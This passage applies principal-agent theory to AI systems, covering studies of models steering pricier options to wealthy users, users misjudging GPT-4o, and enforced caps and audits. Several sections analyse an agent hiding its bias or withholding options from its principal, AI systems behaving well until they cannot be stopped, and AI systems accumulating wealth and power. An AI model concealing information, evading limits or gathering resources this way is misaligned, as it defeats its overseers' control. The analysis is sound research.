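An agent's bias can also depend on whom it is working for. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) ran 325,000 trials in which 13 models recommended flights, health insurance or doctoral programmes. They invented 32 users, one for every combination of five traits with two options each, such as rich or in financial trouble, and healthy or chronically ill. Every user made the same kind of request, such as "I have a meeting in Chicago", and every model chose from the same 200 options. The models could look up the user's profile or read the user's emails.

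Eight of the 13 models recommended more expensive options to wealthier users in every domain with enough valid trials. The table gives the difference in average recommended price between wealthy and poor users for three of the models.

| Model | Flight | Insurance, per month | Flight, when the user asks for the cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $198 | $284 | $20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $177 | $217 | $208 |
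| GPT-5 | $107 | $191 | $21 |

The first two columns don't prove that the agents were biased, because wealthy travellers may prefer a better seat. That preference explains the last column less well, because those users asked for the cheapest flight. Gemini 2.5 Flash still recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poor ones. The models rarely mentioned that they had weighed anything other than price.

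A flat correction can't remove a bias of this kind. On average, the models recommended flights that were $85 more expensive for wealthy users and $51 cheaper for poor ones than when they knew nothing about the user. If the recommendations made without knowledge of the user were ideal, the average bias across the two groups would be only $17, and an overseer who looked only at that average would see almost no problem. Subtracting the $17 would still leave flights $68 too expensive for wealthy users and $68 too cheap for poor ones.

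Blocking access to financial information nearly removed the gap. For flights, gaps of $92 to $198 fell to $17 or less. Blocking other information did not reliably reduce the gap, and GPT-5.5's gap for insurance rose by 40 percent when the model could not see the user's employment. When models could read only the emails, their gap for flights was still, on average, a third of what it was with the full profile.

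Having users state a maximum price also helped, nearly eliminating the gap for most of the capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. These caps were only instructions, whereas a payment system that refused higher prices would have bound every model. Priyanshu and colleagues used invented users who were clearly rich or clearly poor, and each trial was a single exchange, so the gaps for real users may be smaller or larger.

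### People's estimates of an AI system's bias

Users rarely run such tests before they delegate. He, Shorrer and Xia (2026), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, asked 300 Americans to make nine economic choices, and then to predict what an AI system would choose on behalf of a human user. A prediction within 10 percent of the average choice of OpenAI's GPT-4o earned a bonus. These are three of the results:

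| Decision | People's own choice | Their prediction for GPT-4o | GPT-4o's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens given to a stranger, out of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| Tokens bet on a risky gamble, out of 100 | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| Rate of cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% |

In every problem, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. On a scale from 0 (the prediction matches people's choices) to 1 (it matches GPT-4o's), the scores ran from 0.08 to 0.20. People also expected GPT-4o to resemble them personally. Someone who gave the stranger ten tokens more than average predicted that GPT-4o would give about 3.5 more. People who had used AI systems more did not predict any better.

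In a second experiment, 300 new participants made predictions about humans instead. They projected their own choices onto other people about as strongly, but their average predictions were much more accurate. GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer ones may behave more as people expect. The tendency to expect one's own choices from an AI system may last longer, because people with different tastes can't all be right about what the same system will do.

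He and colleagues show that a user who underestimates the bias can be worse off with a better-aligned system. In the running example, suppose the client notices only half of her adviser's bias. If the bias is 0.6, she thinks it is 0.3, which is above the threshold of 0.289, so she decides alone and loses 0.083. If an improved adviser has a bias of 0.5, she thinks it is 0.25, which is below the threshold, so she gives him full discretion and loses 0.25, three times as much. If she noticed only a fifth of the bias, in line with the highest score in the experiment, she would delegate to advisers with a bias of up to 1.44.

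When users project their own tastes onto others, those with more unusual tastes can end up better off. Suppose an AI system always chooses what is best for the average user, and each user underestimates the distance between the average user's ideal and her own by 40 percent. A user whose ideal is 0.4 from the average thinks the distance is 0.24, so she delegates and loses 0.16, the square of the true distance. A user whose ideal is 0.5 away thinks the distance is 0.3, so she realises that the system doesn't suit her, decides alone and loses only 0.083. He et al. prove this pattern in a more general model where users can also pay to learn about the decision themselves.

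### How large the bias could be

Some remedies stop working when the bias is large. In the auditing example, with the same fine, the client has to audit 10 percent of decisions at a bias of 0.2, 50 percent at 0.6 and 92 percent at 2. The bait that keeps a biased monitor honest works only if the monitor's bias has a known limit. An agent defers to an off switch only if its private gain is below the average harm that the switch prevents.

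An enforced cap doesn't need such a limit. With a cap of 0.9, the client's expected loss can't exceed 0.243, however strongly the adviser favours high investments. That is three times her loss from deciding alone, though not catastrophic. A cap on its own is enough only if she knows the direction of the bias. If the adviser might instead want her to invest far too little, she needs a floor as well. Permitting only investments between 0.1 and 0.9 keeps her expected loss to at most 0.243 in either case. These bounds assume that the agent can't get round the rule and that the principal measures everything that matters. The theorems on proxy objectives describe what can happen when the principal leaves out something that matters.

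### Whether the agent optimises

Menus, peer scores and audits backed by fines rely on an agent that compares its options and picks the one it prefers. Bergemann and colleagues defend this assumption by comparing the designer of an AI system to an auctioneer, who can raise revenue without knowing how bidders' brains work. On this *functionalist* view, preferences can be a summary of consistent behaviour and need not describe anything inside the system, just as economists infer what shoppers prefer from what they buy.

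Bergemann and colleagues give two other reasons for the assumption. The first is that one can treat whatever training has reinforced as the system's preferences. The second is that competition should favour systems with coherent preferences, since others can exploit an agent whose choices contradict each other. As evidence, they cite Chen, Liu and colleagues, who found in 2023 that GPT's choices often passed standard tests of consistency, and Mazeika and colleagues, who found in 2025 that larger models' choices contradicted each other less.

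One response is to accept that a model's preferences can depend on the prompt, and to read the results as applying to a given prompt. This makes the results easier to defend but less useful. If the bias changes with every prompt, user and name, a developer can describe any past behaviour by adding another preference, but she can't predict what the agent will do next.

The principal can test whether it helps her to describe the agent as having preferences. She could estimate the bias on one set of tasks and check whether it predicts the agent's choices on another. She could also add a known penalty during training and see whether the agent's actions shift by the amount the principal-agent model predicts. Failed predictions would be evidence against the functionalist view, as would choices that reverse after trivial changes in wording.

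The evidence is mixed. The language model in the experiment on rare audits did not respond to fines as a calculating agent would. But the models that Priyanshu and colleagues tested varied their recommendations systematically. GPT, Gemini and Qwen models largely agreed on which of the wealthy users should get the most expensive options. Priyanshu and colleagues measured this pattern without assuming that the models had intentions or preferences.

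Random errors need different treatment from bias. If an agent's actions are right on average but typically miss by 0.2, the principal loses 0.04, the same as from a constant bias of 0.2. A charge or a fine won't reduce random errors. Averaging the answers of four copies would cut the loss to 0.01 if their errors were independent, but it wouldn't reduce a bias that all four shared. Enforced limits and inspections that correct mistakes help somewhat with both problems, because they don't depend on why the agent went wrong.

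### Whether the principal can keep her promises

If the client can't commit to random audits, they cost ten times as much in the running example, and keeping the number of tests secret no longer helps. AI developers may be unable to commit, because they can rewrite their own rules. Bergemann and colleagues assume that the designer keeps to her mechanism, and leave to future work the case in which she changes it after seeing what the agent does. An agent that expected her to tighten its cap once she learned its bias would have a reason to hide that bias at first.

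The principal must also be able to carry out her threats. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, objected to applying agency theory to advanced AI because most of the theory's models assume a court will enforce any contract, and human institutions might be too weak to punish a very capable system. Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, reply that if people could not enforce contracts with AI systems, they would soon notice and stop using the systems.

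One reader of their essay pointed out that this assumes people will have a chance to learn from mistakes. A system might behave well until people could no longer stop it, or people might notice the problem and carry on because the benefits still seemed larger than the harm. Another reader argued that enforcement is irrelevant because a developer sets an AI system's aims through training instead of signing a contract with it. That answers Armstrong only if training reliably produces the intended aims. Otherwise, the developer must still rely on limits and penalties, and be able to enforce them.

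### Whether the principal knows her own aims

The models measure every loss relative to the principal's true ideal. Suppose she believes her ideal is 0.1 higher than it is. If a charge makes the agent do exactly what she asks, she loses 0.01 per decision, the same as if she gave full discretion to an agent with a bias of 0.1. An agent that knew her true ideal and had a smaller bias would serve her better without any correction.

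Developers have begun to write down what they want from their models. *Claude's Constitution* describes the values and behaviour Anthropic intends for its models, and takes precedence over the company's other guidance and training. Anthropic warns in the document that Claude may not always live up to it. Publishing such a document lets outsiders compare a model's behaviour with its developer's aims. It can't show whether those aims are right, or what a user wants in a case nobody considered. For example, a wealthy traveller who asks for a flight to Chicago may not have decided how much extra she would pay for comfort.

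### Whether the principal can list the possible actions

A principal can forbid or penalize only what she has thought of. Stuart Russell gives the example of a machine that must reverse ocean acidification. It finds a catalyst that works very quickly but uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere, and people suffocate. The economist Daniel Garrett told Carlier and Davidson that it is easy to write a model in which a principal rewards a result without realising that a harmful action could produce it. He thought economists may have paid this case little attention because the conclusion is so immediate.

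The framework of Bergemann and colleagues assumes that the designer knows every action any agent might take, but not which of them a particular agent can carry out. A designer without that knowledge can still protect herself by permitting only the actions on a list. This works for a coding agent with a fixed set of tools, but less well when a permitted action, such as running a program, can have effects she has not imagined.

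A list also gives the agent a reason not to mention some options. In *Optimal Delegation and Information Transmission under Limited Awareness*, Auster and Pavoni (2024) study an agent that knows better than the principal which actions are possible. They find that, under some conditions, the agent does best to leave the principal unaware of some useful actions, because restricting the agent's choice then hurts her more.

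Suppose a coding agent has a bias of 0.3. A developer who knew about repairs of every size would cap them at 0.7. She would lose 0.054 and the agent 0.072. But suppose the agent tells her only about a small patch of size 0.2 and a rewrite of size 0.9, and she doesn't realise that anything else is possible. She permits both, because she would expect to lose 0.173 if she permitted only the patch. The agent then chooses the rewrite whenever the right size is above 0.25. Its loss falls to 0.050 and hers rises to 0.095, which is more than she would have lost by ordering a repair of size 0.5 every time. She could protect herself by asking a second agent, or an engineer, which other repairs are possible.

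### What the theory implies about catastrophe

Economists often measure the loss from relying on an agent by its *agency rents*, what the agent gains beyond the least it would have accepted for the job. These rents are central to a dispute about how dangerous advanced AI would be. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described a future in which AI systems get better at pursuing measurable goals that differ from what people want, and some systems come to seek influence for themselves. The economist Robin Hanson read this as a prediction that smarter agents would extract such large rents that people would be far worse off. He argued that smarter agents do not generally cause larger agency losses, and that anyone who thinks AI is radically different should explain why.

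The running example supports Hanson as long as the bias stays the same. An agent with a bias of 0.1 whose information removes only half the uncertainty leaves the principal with a loss of 0.052, while a fully informed agent with the same bias leaves her with a loss of 0.01. Greater ability hurts her only if something else changes too. The bias might grow with ability, the agent might discover harmful actions she has not ruled out, or its objective might omit something she values. Principal-agent models can show what follows in each case, but not how likely each case is.

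Christiano replied that his scenario doesn't require unusually large rents. He thinks people would probably become richer in absolute terms by using AI systems, but that ordinary rents could gradually make the AI systems rich and powerful too. People would then have a smaller share of influence over the future and might lose a later conflict. He compared this to the rise of China, which makes Americans better off unless it leads to a conflict. Carlier and Davidson agree that agency models don't cover such a loss. For example, if an employee buys a gun with her wages and later shoots her employer, the harm is not an agency rent.

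Carlier and Davidson think agency theory has even less to offer on sudden accidents, in which a very capable system causes a disaster its designers did not foresee. Most models rule out such accidents by assuming that the principal knows all the agent's possible actions. They also found that economists rarely study a principal who reasons less well than her agent. After a long search and conversations with several specialists, they knew of only two papers that did. They add that results in this field often depend heavily on the details of the model, so applying them to a very different situation is risky.

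Hanson answered that people can make this last complaint about any theory. He argued that real employers are often unaware of what their employees might do, so if models without unawareness failed to explain a large share of real agency problems, economists would have good reason to write better ones. He also argued that a model can be informative even if its conclusion follows directly from its assumptions, as with supply and demand, which is very useful. Davidson accepted that AI accidents would involve unawareness on a far larger scale than people have seen before, and that this counts against the scenario. But he thought such unawareness would follow naturally from a sudden and very large gap in intelligence.

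Later work has weakened both positions somewhat. Auster and Pavoni's result isn't obvious from their assumptions, which supports Hanson's view that models of unawareness are worth building. Economists have also begun to study the kind of principal that Carlier and Davidson found missing. In He and colleagues' model, for example, users misjudge their AI system. But none of this work estimates how likely a disaster is, so it doesn't justify Hanson's presumption that AI will resemble earlier agency problems.

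Carlier and Davidson do expect agency models to help with one part of Christiano's scenario, the size of AI systems' rents. Rents tend to be higher when tasks are complex and hard to monitor, and lower when agents compete. Developers can copy an AI system cheaply, so competition could be intense. Wei Dai, commenting on their essay, noted that rents can disappear if the principal can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, and Carlier and Davidson withdrew their claim that agents would inevitably earn some. Competition among copies would reduce what the principal pays for the work, but it would not remove a bias the copies share, so she would still lose b² on every decision she left to them.

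The influence AI systems could build up in this way also depends on how people deploy them. If a developer resets an agent after each task, the agent can't save what it gains. But an agent that keeps its memory and controls a bank account could save money from one task to the next, or spend it on more computing power.
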